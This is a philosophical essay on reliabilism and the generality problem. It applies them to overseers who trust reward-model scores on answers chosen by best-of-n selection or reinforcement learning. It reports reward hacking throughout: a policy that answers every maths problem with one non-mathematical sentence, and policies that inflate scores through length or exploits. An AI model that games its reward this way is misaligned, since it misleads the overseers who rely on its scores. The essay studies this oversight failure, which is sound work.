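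Such features are easy to find with a reward model. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, a trained policy answered every problem with the same sentence, which contained no mathematics. The feature "consists of that sentence" describes only the wording, yet every belief that an answer with this feature solved the problem was false. For any prompt, exploits and good answers are different texts, so a sufficiently detailed description of the wording can separate them.

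One could also restrict the features to natural kinds, meaning kinds that figure in laws of nature, which would probably exclude "with maples nearby". But psychology, neurology and chemistry classify the same process differently, and Dutant and Olsson see no guarantee that combining those classifications would yield another natural kind. The overseers have a more immediate problem. "The best of a hundred responses by score" hardly figures in a law of nature, so the restriction would probably remove the distinction that made Beebe's rule useful.

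Dutant and Olsson also show that a belief can belong to two different broadest homogeneous types. Suppose a type has two possible features, and its beliefs are false only when both are missing. A belief with both features then belongs to two equally good candidate types, one defined by each feature. This problem is less serious than the collapse. If the beliefs that two homogeneous types share count as an allowable subtype of each, both types must have that subtype's success rate, so the choice between them doesn't affect whether the belief is justified.

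### Kampa's restriction

In *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, Kampa accepts that Beebe's rule fails but thinks a further condition can save it. Beebe required all members of a type to share a problem, a procedure and an architecture. Kampa adds that a narrower type is admissible only if its problem, procedure and architecture together apply to a narrower set of processes than the original type's do. The relevant type is the broadest admissible type that is homogeneous.

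He illustrates this with a type that has five members, three of which produce true beliefs and two false ones. Beebe's rule splits the type according to whether the beliefs are true. If all five members solve the same problem by the same procedure on the same kind of system, Kampa's condition rules out the split, and the type keeps its success rate of 60%. The condition also rules out narrowing the type to Wednesdays, because the day makes no difference to the problem, the procedure or the kind of system.

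But it seems to exclude too much. Seeing a duck on a sunny day is more reliable than seeing one in fog, and the weather is outside the observer's head. Kampa replies that an information-processing problem consists partly of its inputs, and that a duck seen clearly produces different visual inputs from one seen through fog. "Seeing in good conditions" therefore involves a narrower problem than "seeing" and is an admissible type.

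This reply may bring back the collapse. The problem "multiply 2 by 2" has narrower inputs than "multiply two whole numbers". If narrower inputs make a narrower problem, "finding 2 × 2 by adding" is admissible, and its success rate is 100%. Any number of children can add 2 and 2, so types can avoid the single case problem only if something more than being shareable by different people is required, contrary to what Kampa expects. A thousand overseers could likewise read the same score on the same bad answer and all be wrong.

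Tolly (2019), in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, argues that Kampa's rule faces problems as serious as those that defeated Beebe's. On one interpretation, the rule makes types far too narrow. On another, it leaves unclear what reliabilism implies about particular beliefs. The multiplication example shows one way types can become too narrow. To avoid this, a defender of the rule would have to explain which differences in input create a new problem, and that is very close to what the rule was supposed to settle.

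Kampa's condition distinguishes the wrong process types when applied to the overseers. Best-of-100 selection changes how often each text appears but not which texts are possible, so the second overseer's inputs are not a narrower set than the first's, and the rule ignores the difference between the two overseers. "Answers consisting of that one sentence" is a narrower set, however, so if Kampa's reply applies to texts as it does to views of a duck, the rule allows divisions that lead back to the collapse.

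### Selection as part of the process

A reliabilist could instead count the selection as part of the process. The second overseer's process type would then be "believing a score on an output chosen for that score", whether or not she knew about the selection. Some existing ideas support this rule, but it is not established in the literature.

Selection helps to cause her verdict. If the system had not compared a hundred responses, she would usually have seen a different answer and formed a belief about that one. Kelly Becker has proposed that the relevant type is "the narrowest, content-neutral process that is causally operative in belief production" (quoted in Baker-Hytch 2018, *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*). "Content-neutral" means that the description may not mention what the person comes to believe. This standard normally excludes Wednesday, because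 the day has no effect on the belief, but selection by score seems to qualify. The standard also avoids referring to evidence or justification, as reliabilism requires.

The proposal fits many people's judgments about similar cases outside AI. Suppose a lawyer interviews a hundred experts and calls the one whose opinion most favours her client, and a juror believes that expert. The juror reasons just as he would if the court had picked an expert at random, but his trust seems less well placed, even if he doesn't know about the other ninety-nine.

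One objection to the proposal is that the juror and the second overseer do nothing differently from people who receive an unselected opinion or answer. Goldman's restriction to events in the believer's nervous system would exclude the selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes reliabilism as a historical theory, but the relevant history is that of the believer's own cognitive processes. On this view, a hidden selection can make the overseer's verdict false without making it badly formed.

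Goldman's restriction is not decisive, however. Olsson quotes a later passage in which Goldman admits that some of his own examples violate it and that it would not single out a unique type anyway. We also have a reason to relax it here, because the overseer has handed the assessment of the answer to a machine. Almost everything that makes her verdict true or false happens outside her head, so if we consider only how she reads a number, we will learn only whether she reads numbers well.

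Once the process extends beyond her head, it is unclear where it begins. As Weatherson points out, one belief can complete several overlapping processes. This one could begin when the system compared the hundred responses, when reinforcement learning shaped the policy that wrote them, or when the developers chose this reward model because it did well on a benchmark. These starting points lead to different success rates. In the 1,000-response example, best-of-16 selections were far less reliable with the trained policy than with the ordinary one, but someone who starts the process at the choice among sixteen responses will put selections from both policies in one type.

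A reasonable stopping rule would trace the process back to the first step that used this reward model's scores to select or train something. That would include best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and exclude who wrote the prompt. Each included step favours outputs the reward model overrates, so a later high score from the same model is weaker evidence than it appears. But developers may train a policy against one reward model and check its answers with another. If both models learned from the same comparisons, they may overrate the same outputs, and the rule would leave out the training step that favoured those outputs.

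"Chosen for that score" is also a broad description. It covers both the best of two responses, where 97.7% of the overseer's verdicts would be true, and the best of 500, where 0.7% would be. To avoid another no-distinction problem, the type has to include the number of responses. It also has to include the policy and perhaps the kind of prompt, since these change the success rate too. Becker's rule requires the narrowest type that qualifies, which might include the particular hundred responses the system compared. With those fixed, the reward model would choose the same answer every time.

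Baker-Hytch argues that for some beliefs there is no suitable level of detail between these extremes. His examples are inferences from complex evidence, not simply beliefs with long causal histories. In one, a historian concludes that a king freed a group of slaves. His evidence is a chronicler's report that the slaves gained their freedom at about that time, coins on which their descendants thank the king, and two texts which together suggest that the king's critics resented losing the slaves. In a slightly different history, an assassin kills the king before he can free the slaves, they free themselves, and the historian reaches the same conclusion, now false, from weaker evidence.

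If the type is "inference from archaeological finds and manuscripts", it covers both conclusions, so they count as equally well supported. If the type names the particular reports and coins, it applies in so few possible circumstances that Baker-Hytch doubts whether one can meaningfully call it reliable. He compares this to judging whether a car starts reliably by trying it only in a garage at 18 to 22 degrees, just after a mechanic has fully checked it.

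The process type is easier to choose for an overseer who simply believes a score than for the historian. Baker-Hytch contrasts his examples with beliefs that have a simple basis, such as reading the time from a watch, and believing a passing score is of that kind. Developers can also repeat best-of-100 on thousands of prompts, so "believing a score on the best of a hundred responses from this policy" covers many cases without being hopelessly broad. But an overseer may also weigh the developer's test reports, the length of the policy's training and an odd passage on page twelve. Her verdict then depends on a particular combination of evidence, as the historian's does, and a success rate for selected outputs in general no longer measures the reliability of the process she used.

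To reach the simpler verdict, a reliabilist who is reluctant to treat a computer's selection as part of the overseer's thinking can instead keep the process type broad and count its successes only in a restricted set of cases.

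## The range of cases over which reliability is measured

Suppose the process type is "believing this reward model", with no mention of selection. An overseer who receives one response per prompt then uses the same type of process as an overseer who unknowingly receives the best of a hundred. A reliabilist can still distinguish the two overseers by measuring the process's reliability over different cases for each. Reliabilists disagree about which cases to count. Beddor notes that some choose situations close to the believer's own, while others choose situations in which conditions are normal for the process.

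### Every possible input

The most inclusive range contains every input the process could receive. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues against it with the example of a user who cannot see a picture and believes whatever an image classifier reports about it. The developer may have measured an accuracy above 90% on test pictures, but those are a tiny sample of possible pictures. If every possible picture counts, nearly all learned models are unreliable, because most possible pictures are meaningless static and classifiers usually have no way to answer "none of these". Buijsman also cites an experiment showing errors on realistic pictures, in which a classifier recognized vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified them in 97% of possible poses, and mistook a scooter doing a wheelie for a parachute.

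Buijsman assumes that people can nevertheless form justified beliefs by relying on such programs for the tasks they do well. If he is right, reliability has to be measured over a smaller range of cases.

His conclusion also holds for an overseer's verdicts. Almost any reward model is accurate over all possible texts because it rejects gibberish, but the overseer forms her belief only about texts that pass. Suppose that as many as 10^3,000 of the 10^4,699 possible 1,000-token texts are good answers, and that the reward model passes all of these and only one in a trillion bad texts. Bad texts then outnumber good ones among those that pass by about 10^1,687 to one. Over this range, "believing a passing score" is almost never right, even with an excellent reward model.

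### Similar content and similar input

Buijsman proposes restricting the range by both the content of the belief and the input. The restriction by content keeps the cases in which the process produces a similar belief or should have done so. An image classifier can be good at recognizing hammers and bad at recognizing printers, so when it reports a hammer, its record with printers should not count, but pictures of hammers that it missed should.

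He measures reliability over cases whose inputs differ from the actual one only in modest and plausible ways. For a photograph of a face, these include similar faces but not the same face with a third eye. His main example is a set of programs that classify people's gender from photographs. Their accuracy was around 99% for white men but as low as 65.3% for another group. On his proposal, a user can be justified in believing the result for a white man's face without being justified in believing it for a face from the other group.

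He adds that the process must not succeed by accident. Training can rule out accident by fitting a process to the cases it handles well, though he leaves a full account of this to later work. A theorist may not pick the range by looking for cases where the process succeeds, and the range must be reasonably large. The size requirement deals with Lyons's example of a child who multiplies by adding, because any reasonably large range includes many products she gets wrong.

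In the 1,000-response example, suppose an overseer believes "this answer is good" about each of the 610 responses that pass. These include all 600 good ones, so 98.4% of her beliefs are true. But a reward model gives a number, and she may take the ten highest scores to mean that an answer is excellent. All ten belong to exploits, so all ten of those beliefs are false. If she called the hundred highest-scoring answers excellent, at most 90% of those beliefs could be true.

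The proposal does not settle how finely to divide the content. Suppose two people see the same exploit with the same top score. One concludes only that the answer is good, so the relevant rate is 98.4%. The other concludes that it is excellent and infers from this that it is good. Her belief that it is excellent has a success rate of zero, and Goldman requires inferences to start from justified beliefs, so her belief that it is good is unjustified. It seems odd that their justification for the same conclusion should differ so much.

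Measured reliability also depends on whether the content is divided by subject. In the version of the example where exploits make up half of the responses to one prompt in fifty, suppose that the other half contains good and plainly bad responses in the usual proportions. Only 38% of the passing answers to those prompts are good, compared with all of the passing answers to other prompts. If the affected prompts are the ones about dosing software, the overseer's rate depends on whether "this dosing program is safe" is similar enough to "this answer is good" for the two to be counted together.

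Buijsman's decision to count missed cases also suits an overseer poorly. Suppose another reward model passes no bad responses but rejects ten of the 600 good ones. Every response she accepts is good, yet his proposal gives the model a rate of 590 out of 600, or 98.3%, almost the same as for the model with exploits. The ten misses deprive her of good responses, but they never lead her to believe falsely that a response is good.

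The restriction on inputs requires a way to measure the distance between texts. Suppose a forty-page report is sound except for one line of code that doubles a dose. If distance is measured word by word, the closest texts are copies with a few words changed. Nearly all of these still contain the error, so a reward model that passes the original will probably be wrong about most of them. But the model may be right about most of the closest texts if distance is measured by subject and style, because those are other competent reports on dosing software. A very narrow range tends to group good answers with good answers and exploits with exploits, which brings back the collapse that defeated Beebe's rule. Buijsman acknowledges that the range must be neither too small nor too large but does not say how to find the right size.

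His measure of distance also deliberately ignores how people use the process. If both overseers receive the same text, the range is the same for both, and best-of-100 selection makes no difference. Selection might still matter because changes are required to be plausible. But in the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, a sentence that was an implausible answer before training became a policy's only answer, so we would need to decide which policy's outputs determine what is plausible.

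### Fake barns

In *Transglobal Reliabilism*, Henderson and Horgan (2006) defend a much wider range. According to Buijsman, they argue for it with two cases set in an area full of barn façades. All the yellow buildings there are real barns, but many of the others are fakes. Athena has long experience of recognizing barns, but she mistakes many of the façades for real ones. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday. It happened to be yellow, and she now believes that every yellow building is a barn.

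Fortuna is nearly always right in this area, while Athena is often wrong. Yet only Athena's beliefs seem justified. Henderson and Horgan explain this by counting successes across a wide range of possible worlds, where Athena's method does well and Fortuna's does badly. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, describes a later version of their view in which the range consists of worlds that would seem the same as ours in experience but might otherwise differ.

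The best-of-100 overseer resembles Athena because a hidden feature of her surroundings has filled them with convincing fakes. But she has the same experience as the overseer who receives unselected answers, so the same range of worlds matches their experience, and their justification is the same. Whether both are justified depends on the weight, within that range, of worlds in which developers optimize hard against the reward model. We can't determine that weight by counting such worlds, because there are infinitely many of them.

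Fortuna's counterpart would be a reward model that has learned to favour long answers. It does well only where longer answers tend to be better, so measuring its reliability over a wide range of cases gives a sensible result.

The philosopher Peter Graham objects that perception itself may not be reliable over such a wide range. Some birds recognize mates by beak colour, which works in their habitat but would fail in many other possible habitats. Graham thinks Fortuna's beliefs are unjustified because she is right only by luck. Buijsman agrees, and adds that a small change to the input, repainting a barn, would defeat her method. He thinks Athena keeps her justification if the area of fakes is small, but loses it if the area is large and varied enough to fill the range, although she may be blameless.

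### Normal conditions

According to Buijsman, Graham himself proposes counting cases in normal conditions, meaning the conditions in which the process acquired its function of producing true beliefs, whether through natural selection or learning. On this view, a set of plastic maples need not count against Smith's eyesight, because human vision did not acquire its function among plastic trees.

One could identify a reward model's normal conditions by its training data, which consists of comparisons between ordinary responses. Over cases like those, 98.4% of the verdicts in the example are true. One could also identify normal conditions by the designers' purpose. Developers build reward models to select responses and train policies, so they should expect the models to judge outputs that optimization has favoured. Optimizing against a reward model is therefore an intended use, unlike using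 an oven thermometer on a patient. If the developers intend to use best-of-100, the rate of true verdicts in the example is 36.6%.

Buijsman considers defining normal conditions by the training data or by the designers' intentions, and finds neither satisfactory. Training data can omit ordinary situations. One classifier misread a stop sign as a speed-limit sign because the sign had a few pieces of tape on it, which its training pictures had not included. Designers' intentions can be too ambitious or too modest. The designers of GPT-3, an early large language model, probably did not foresee many of the tasks it could perform, but users can still be justified in relying on it for those tasks.

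A reward model's training data differs by design from the cases it is meant to score, because the comparisons usually come from a policy that the developers intend to change. For an image classifier, the two should match, and developers can treat a mismatch as an oversight.

A reward model's history does not resolve the conflict. Suppose developers train several reward models on the same comparisons and keep the one that produces the best policy. Ordinary responses shaped its parameters, but the developers chose it for how it performed under optimization. Graham's account could tie its function to either stage. The designers' purpose also doesn't determine a single reliability figure, because they may intend only mild optimization, such as best-of-5, where 95.1% of the verdicts are true.

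### Cases that could easily have happened

Another option is to count cases that could easily have happened instead of the actual one. This is similar to the safety condition in theories of knowledge. As Beddor defines it, a person knows something only if her belief is true in all the nearest possible worlds where she forms it by the same method. Justification allows for some error, so a reliabilist would require the belief to be true only in most of those worlds.

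Language models generate responses partly at random, so the smallest change to the best-of-100 overseer's situation is for the policy to generate a different hundred responses to the same prompt. Across such repetitions, 36.6% of her verdicts are true, compared with 98.4% for the overseer who receives one response. The two therefore differ in reliability over this range, even though neither knows about the selection and the process type does not include it.

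The system could easily have produced a different set of responses on this occasion, because it draws them at random each time it answers a prompt. Someone could object that changing the number of responses from a hundred to one is also a small change, since it may involve editing a single setting. But that setting stays the same until somebody changes it, so the number could not easily have been different on this occasion.

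Buijsman rejects this range for a different reason. If a gender classifier is used on the whole population, the next photograph could easily show someone from a group it often misclassifies. Suppose half of the photographs show white men, for whom its accuracy is 99%, and half show people from the group for whom its accuracy is 65.3%. Its overall accuracy is about 82%, yet 99% seems the better figure for a white man's face.

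A combined rule can avoid this difficulty by keeping the prompt and the selection method fixed and counting only new draws of the responses. The rate would then describe both this kind of question and how the answer reached the overseer. However, someone must still decide whether to keep the exact prompt or include similar ones, which makes a large difference if exploits are concentrated on a few prompts.

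### Which period to count

Even after choosing a type and a set of possible situations, a reliabilist has to decide which period to measure reliability over. Frise calls this the temporality problem. The problem arises for weather forecasts because their accuracy changes over the years.

A reward model can become less reliable over a single training run even if its parameters stay fixed. Suppose reinforcement learning proceeds in stages, each stage triples the ratio of exploits to good responses, and an overseer accepts the same number of passing answers at each stage.

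| Stage | Exploits per 600 good responses | True verdicts at this stage | True verdicts so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 2 | 30 | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| 3 | 90 | 87.0% | 93.5% |
| 4 | 270 | 69.0% | 87.4% |
| 5 | 810 | 42.6% | 78.4% |

Frise describes five ways to choose the period. If a process needs a success rate of at least 80% to be reliable, and training ends after stage 5, they give these results:

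- Proximate reliability counts only beliefs formed around the time in question, so the overseer's process is reliable until stage 3.
- Historical reliability counts all beliefs formed so far, so the process is reliable until stage 4.
- Enduring reliability requires the record so far to be good enough at every time, including future times. The process is therefore unreliable even at stage 1, because of what will happen at stage 5.
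- Opportune reliability uses the record up to one special time. If that time is stage 3, the process counts as reliable at every stage.
- Period reliability uses the record within one fixed period. If that period is stage 5, the process counts as unreliable at every stage.

Frise argues that none of these solves the problem. One of his objections is to periods that include the distant past. Everyone agrees that guessing does not justify beliefs, so a reliabilist must hold that guesses are mostly wrong in the relevant period. But perhaps our distant ancestors' guesses drew on information that their senses took in unconsciously, and were mostly right. A reliabilist whose period includes those guesses could rule out this possibility without any historical research, which Frise finds absurd.

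Frise also objects that when a process's success rate is close to the threshold for reliability, one more true or false belief can decide whether the process is reliable, and so whether that belief is justified. If the rate keeps crossing the threshold, someone watching a sunset might be justified in believing that the sun is still setting at one moment, unjustified at the next and justified again after that, without noticing any change. *Does reliabilism have a temporality problem?* (2019) replies that Frise's argument faces serious difficulties of interpretation and gives no new reason to reject reliabilism.

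These objections are weaker for a reward model if the rate is a probability under the current policy instead of a tally of past verdicts. Developers can save the policy at each stage and examine new responses from it, so they don't have to deduce its behaviour from a theory of justification. One more false verdict leaves the policy unchanged, so it cannot push the process below the threshold. A training update still can, without the overseer noticing. But a thermometer that slowly loses its calibration also becomes too inaccurate at some point, whether or not its user notices. The current policy is the most relevant one for an overseer deciding whether to accept an answer today, so the reward model's good record at stage 1 is little help at stage 5.

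### How using a reward model changes its cases

Many instruments become less reliable because the world around them changes. Buijsman mentions programs that accurately predicted demand for products until the Covid-19 pandemic, when people suddenly bought far more hand gel and face masks. In reinforcement learning, however, the reward model's own scores help cause the change that makes it less reliable.

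When the policy happens to write an exploit, the high score makes similar responses more likely, so the next batch contains more of them. Athena would be in a similar situation if builders noted which façades fooled her and put up more of them.

A standard result about reinforcement learning shows how quickly this can happen. Let β be the weight of the KL penalty. The policy that achieves the best balance between a high score and a low penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The ratio of exploits to good responses is therefore:

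new ratio = starting ratio × e^(gap/β)

Here "gap" is the difference between an exploit's score and a good response's score, assuming all exploits get one score and all good responses get another. With a gap of 1.1, the ratio triples when β is 1, grows ninefold when β is 1/2, and grows about 81-fold when β is 1/4 (stage 5 in the table). The reward model scores each response the same way whatever β is, but the developers' choice of β determines how many of the model's passing scores are correct.

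Best-of-n also changes which cases reach the overseer, but the effect does not build up. In the example, best-of-100 gives 36.6% no matter how often people use it, whereas in reinforcement learning a success rate measured before an update may not hold after it.

The range "cases that this reward model meets" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how developers will use the scores. A good test result may encourage them to optimize the policy harder, which can make the result less relevant. They can retrain the reward model on new comparisons of the policy's latest outputs, but they then need to test the new version because its parameters have changed.

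### Grading recommendations by range

Rather than choosing a single range, one could report how far the support for a recommendation extends. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose doing this for choices between two options. They use "warrant" for a property of a recommendation, not of a belief. One of their examples asks whether a laptop or a tablet is preferable for college students. A refinement narrows the question, for instance to engineering students. An extension broadens it or moves it to a related group, such as high-school students. They distinguish four grades:

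- No warrant means that the recommendation lacks support even for the original question.
- Conditional warrant means that it has support for the original question but not for some reasonable refinement.
- Basic warrant means that it has support for every reasonable refinement but not for some reasonable extension.
- Strong warrant means that it has support for all reasonable refinements and extensions.

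Nobody can observe these grades directly, so Vardi and Sedoc estimate them by checking whether a language model changes its recommendation. They repeat the original question ten times, present it in different forms, and then ask eight narrower questions (refinements) and eight broader or related ones (extensions). If the model reverses even once on the repeated or reformulated questions, the grade is no warrant. If it first reverses on a refinement, the grade is conditional, and if it first reverses on an extension, the grade is basic.

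The researchers tested seven models on 100 questions without a readily verifiable answer. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 25 recommendations were graded as having no warrant, 26 conditional warrant, 13 basic warrant and 36 strong warrant. For six of the seven models, people agreed with one another significantly more on questions where the recommendation had a higher grade (rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.59). On 40 further questions, whose grades the researchers had fixed in advance with experts' help, the models' estimates matched those grades exactly in 30% to 60% of cases, depending on the model.

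This is some evidence that the grades measure more than a model's habits, but people can agree and still be wrong. Participants split about 64% to 36% when asked whether coal or solar power has a greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy.

The proposal removes the need to choose one range, but the grade still depends on which variations count as reasonable. For example, a laptop may be the better choice for every kind of college student but not for high-school students. The recommendation then has basic warrant if high-school students are a reasonable extension, and strong warrant if they are not and no other extension reverses it. Vardi and Sedoc deliberately leave "reasonable" undefined, and compare it to nearness in theories of knowledge, which philosophers often leave undefined too. But they require people to decide whether a variation is reasonable without considering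 whether it reverses the recommendation. This prevents anyone from choosing variations to get a particular grade, but it does not establish which ones belong in the range. In the experiments, a language model generated most of the variations from fixed instructions, and a user can at least see which ones reversed the recommendation.

These tests also pose a difficulty for an overseer because they vary the question but not how the answer was selected. Repeating the question reveals nothing about a reward model whose scores don't vary between repetitions. Changing the question may not help either. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, the sentence without mathematics scored highly whatever the problem, so the recommendation "accept this answer" could stay the same across all problems and earn the highest grade while being wrong each time.

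Vardi and Sedoc recognize that a "stubborn" model might receive strong warrant for every recommendation, and suggest looking for models whose grades are uniformly high across very different questions. This check could expose a reward model that approves of almost everything, but it could miss one that judges ordinary answers well and fails only on the outputs that optimization finds.

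## Whether reliability alone can warrant a verdict

Even if reliabilists agreed on a process type and a range of cases, a verdict could come from a highly reliable process and still seem badly founded. Suppose a reward model ignores content and passes any answer that is long and neatly formatted. Out of 1,000 ordinary answers, half of them good, it passes 475 of the good ones, because a policy that can answer a question well usually writes more, and only 25 of the bad ones. The reward model is right about 950 of the 1,000 answers, and 475 of the 500 that pass are good, so "believing a passing score" is 95% reliable over these answers. An overseer who accepts a long, correct answer has a true belief from a reliable process, but the answer passed because of its length.

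Real models pick up such habits. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* describes an image classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies that relied on irrelevant features such as snow, and so mistook a husky for a wolf. In the *Nemotron-Cascade* experiments, a policy trained with the smallest reward model tended to raise its score by writing longer responses.

### Had the answer been bad

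Robert Nozick's 1981 sensitivity condition for knowledge captures part of what seems wrong here. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's statement of it, the person would not have held the belief if it had been false. Beddor adds that the person must use the same method in both situations. Applied to the overseer's verdict, the condition requires that the answer would have failed if it had been bad.

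Whether her belief is sensitive depends on how the answer would have gone wrong. If the policy had written the same forty pages with a wrong dose in one line, the answer would have been just as long and would have passed, so her belief is insensitive. But perhaps this policy makes mistakes mainly when it doesn't understand a question, and then writes only two paragraphs. A bad answer would then probably have been short and failed, which makes her belief sensitive. Nozick's condition covers only the nearest situations in which the belief is false, so someone has to decide which of these two is nearer.

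Sensitivity is also too strict a requirement for warrant. If an overseer believes that a bad answer is good, the nearest situation in which the answer is bad is the actual one, and the overseer still believes it is good there. So only true beliefs can be sensitive, as Beddor notes, but a warranted verdict can be false. Even a careful reward model would fail the condition if the nearest bad version of an answer contained an error it missed.

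The condition is more useful for comparing reward models. Suppose a second model reads the content and detects nine in ten single-line errors. Like the length-based model, it judges 95% of ordinary answers correctly, so held-out accuracy doesn't distinguish them. But if someone adds a single-line error to each of a hundred good long answers, the second model rejects 90 of them and the length-based model rejects none.

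The difference matters once developers train a policy against the length-based model. If the policy learns to make every answer long but half are still bad, every answer passes and only 50% of the overseer's verdicts are true. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) mentions a natural cue that fails in a similar way. Dragonflies use polarized light to find water, but oil polarizes light far more strongly, so they often land in pools of oil and get stuck.

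### The case for reliability alone

A committed reliabilist can reply that nothing was wrong with the overseer's verdict on the ordinary answer. Smart and colleagues retell Feldman's example of an expert bird-watcher and a novice who both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. Only the expert's belief is justified, because the novice is guessing. Yet the expert may be unable to say which features she used, and some of them might surprise her. If an unexpected cue can justify her belief, then an equally reliable cue such as length can justify the overseer's verdict.

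On this view, reliability also explains what is wrong with the length-based model. Verdicts based on its scores are true 95% of the time for ordinary answers and 50% of the time for the trained policy's answers. Requiring the score to depend on the "right" features would help only if it made verdicts true more often, and a success rate over the appropriate class would already reflect that.

Durán has developed the fullest version of computational reliabilism. According to Durán, in *Beyond transparency*, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. Like Alston, he means a propensity and not just a past record. The user need not understand the algorithm's inner workings. Durán looks instead for what he calls reliability indicators, which are of three types:

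- technical performance, such as accuracy, low error rates and tolerance of new conditions
- scientific practice, such as how well the algorithm implements the relevant concepts and theories
- social scrutiny, such as debate, independent testing and replication

No single indicator guarantees reliability, and each one's importance varies with the context. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched local clinicians' best diagnoses.

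Durán's main example of an unreliable algorithm is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to distinguish criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using about 1,850 identity photographs. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.954. This is the chance that the network ranks a random photograph from one group above a random photograph from the other, though Durán takes it to mean that the network classified about 95% of the photographs correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán nevertheless holds that nobody could justifiably believe on this basis that a person is a criminal, however accurate the network was, because it used only facial traits and no theory or concept of criminality.

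This example leaves it unclear whether Durán thinks reliability is enough. The indicators might only be evidence of how the algorithm would perform outside its test data. A network that ignores everything known about crime might do badly on photographs from another source, and Durán doubts that its accuracy would hold up on larger and more varied data. On this reading, reliability alone would still warrant the output. But if the network's output remains unjustified however accurate it is, the indicators are an additional requirement. The two readings give different results in the long-answer case. The length-based reward model can still warrant verdicts on ordinary answers if the indicators are only evidence, but not if they are an additional requirement, because the model contains nothing that corresponds to the quality of an answer.

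### Rare but serious errors

The philosopher Paul Humphreys objects that a high success rate can hide rare but serious errors. Suppose a face-recognition program has always identified the right suspect and then names an innocent person. Its success rate hardly changes, but Humphreys thinks such an error can be reason enough to stop calling the program reliable.

Durán illustrates the objection with the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after its launch in 1996. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, but the number was too large to fit. According to Durán, the system had worked in all its earlier uses, so it was reliable if judged only by how often it had succeeded.

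Durán's reply distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. If a serious error does not recur when someone runs the algorithm again under similar conditions, it may have been bad luck, and users can go on regarding the algorithm as reliable. If it recurs, it is probably systematic, and the remedy depends on what was wrong with the reliability indicators:

- An indicator may hold only under certain conditions. A face-recognition program tested on uncovered faces may fail when people wear masks. Users should then suspend their trust until the conditions return or someone adapts the program.
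- An indicator may be the wrong one, like predictive accuracy in the criminality example. Users may keep relying on it only until a better one is available that would make them give up the belief.
- An indicator may be missing. NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán gives the relevant community authority to override the algorithm's results in such cases.

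He adds that some serious errors are inevitable, and that withdrawing trust after a single one comes close to demanding certainty.

Some parts of this reply suit reward models better than others. Running a reward model again on the same answer is not a useful test, because a model with fixed parameters repeats all its errors, so all of them would count as systematic. The advice to suspend trust when conditions change fits much better. Best-of-100 selection is such a change for a reward model tested on single responses, so on Durán's account the overseer should wait for evidence about selected answers before trusting the model. But this advice restricts the class of cases, and she can follow it only if she knows which changes matter.

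One version of Humphreys's objection does not depend on how much harm an error causes. Suppose one of the 10,000 test answers is forty pages of neatly formatted nonsense and gets the highest score of all. This error lowers held-out accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point, but it is strong evidence that the reward model responds to something other than content and would therefore do badly on answers optimized for high scores. A reliabilist can accept this, because the error is evidence about the model's success rate on another class of answers. The example shows that someone assessing a reward model should examine its errors as well as count them.

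### Contesting a verdict

Smart and colleagues accept that a reliable model can justify belief in its outputs even if nobody can explain them, but they deny that reliability can morally justify decisions with serious consequences for people. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. A model may correctly predict the rate of re-arrest among 10,000 prisoners, but a prisoner who stays in jail because of her score cannot present extenuating circumstances to it. They argue that morally justified decisions must be open to challenge and that someone must be accountable for them. They therefore recommend a "moral wrapper" of human procedures around the model.

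This criticism concerns what people may do with a verdict, and a reliabilist about belief can accept all of it. If the dosing program harmed a patient, the 99% figure would not show who was responsible or give the patient a way to object. But challenges to a decision can raise the generality problem. A prisoner who argues that her circumstances set her apart from the 10,000 is arguing that the model's success rate for that group is the wrong one to apply to her.

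*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado 2024) criticizes the epistemic theory itself. It raises three challenges. The first concerns how warrant passes from the properties that supposedly make a method reliable, the second whether an account of an artifact's reliability can leave out its internal features, and the third the opacity of errors. The length-based reward model shows why the second and third matter. Whether its 95% success rate will last through training depends on an internal feature, its response to length. An overseer who cannot tell why it makes mistakes also cannot tell which new answers will produce more of them. A reliabilist can treat internal features as causes of reliability rather than as separate sources of warrant, but must then explain how an external test alone could establish how far that reliability extends.

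### What fixes the class

The generality problem supports a more direct argument against reliability-only views:

1. A success rate can warrant a verdict only as the rate for some class of cases.
2. A verdict belongs to many classes, whose rates can differ as much as 98.4% and 36.6%.
3. The rates do not determine which class counts. Always using the most reliable class would make every true verdict warranted, and Beebe's more careful rule collapsed in a similar way.
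4. Something other than a success rate must therefore pick the class.
5. So a verdict's warrant never comes from reliability alone.

A reliabilist can accept the first four steps and reject the fifth. A car's average speed depends on which stretch of road one measures, but choosing the stretch does not make the car go faster. Likewise, something other than the success rate may determine the class, but once the class is fixed, the success rate alone determines how well warranted the verdict is.

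Whether this reply succeeds depends on how the reliabilist chooses the class. Becker's rule uses the causes of the belief, and Lyons's uses the steps of a mental algorithm. Neither refers to evidence or good reasoning, so a reliabilist who adopts either can still explain warrant entirely in terms of causes and truth. But if the relevant cases are those a sensible overseer would consider similar, the theory already relies on a judgment about evidence. The fifth step therefore doesn't follow from the other four. Still, the reply only describes what a complete theory would achieve. Until a reliabilist can say why the overseer's answer belongs with the 10,000 test answers, the 99% does not warrant her verdict.

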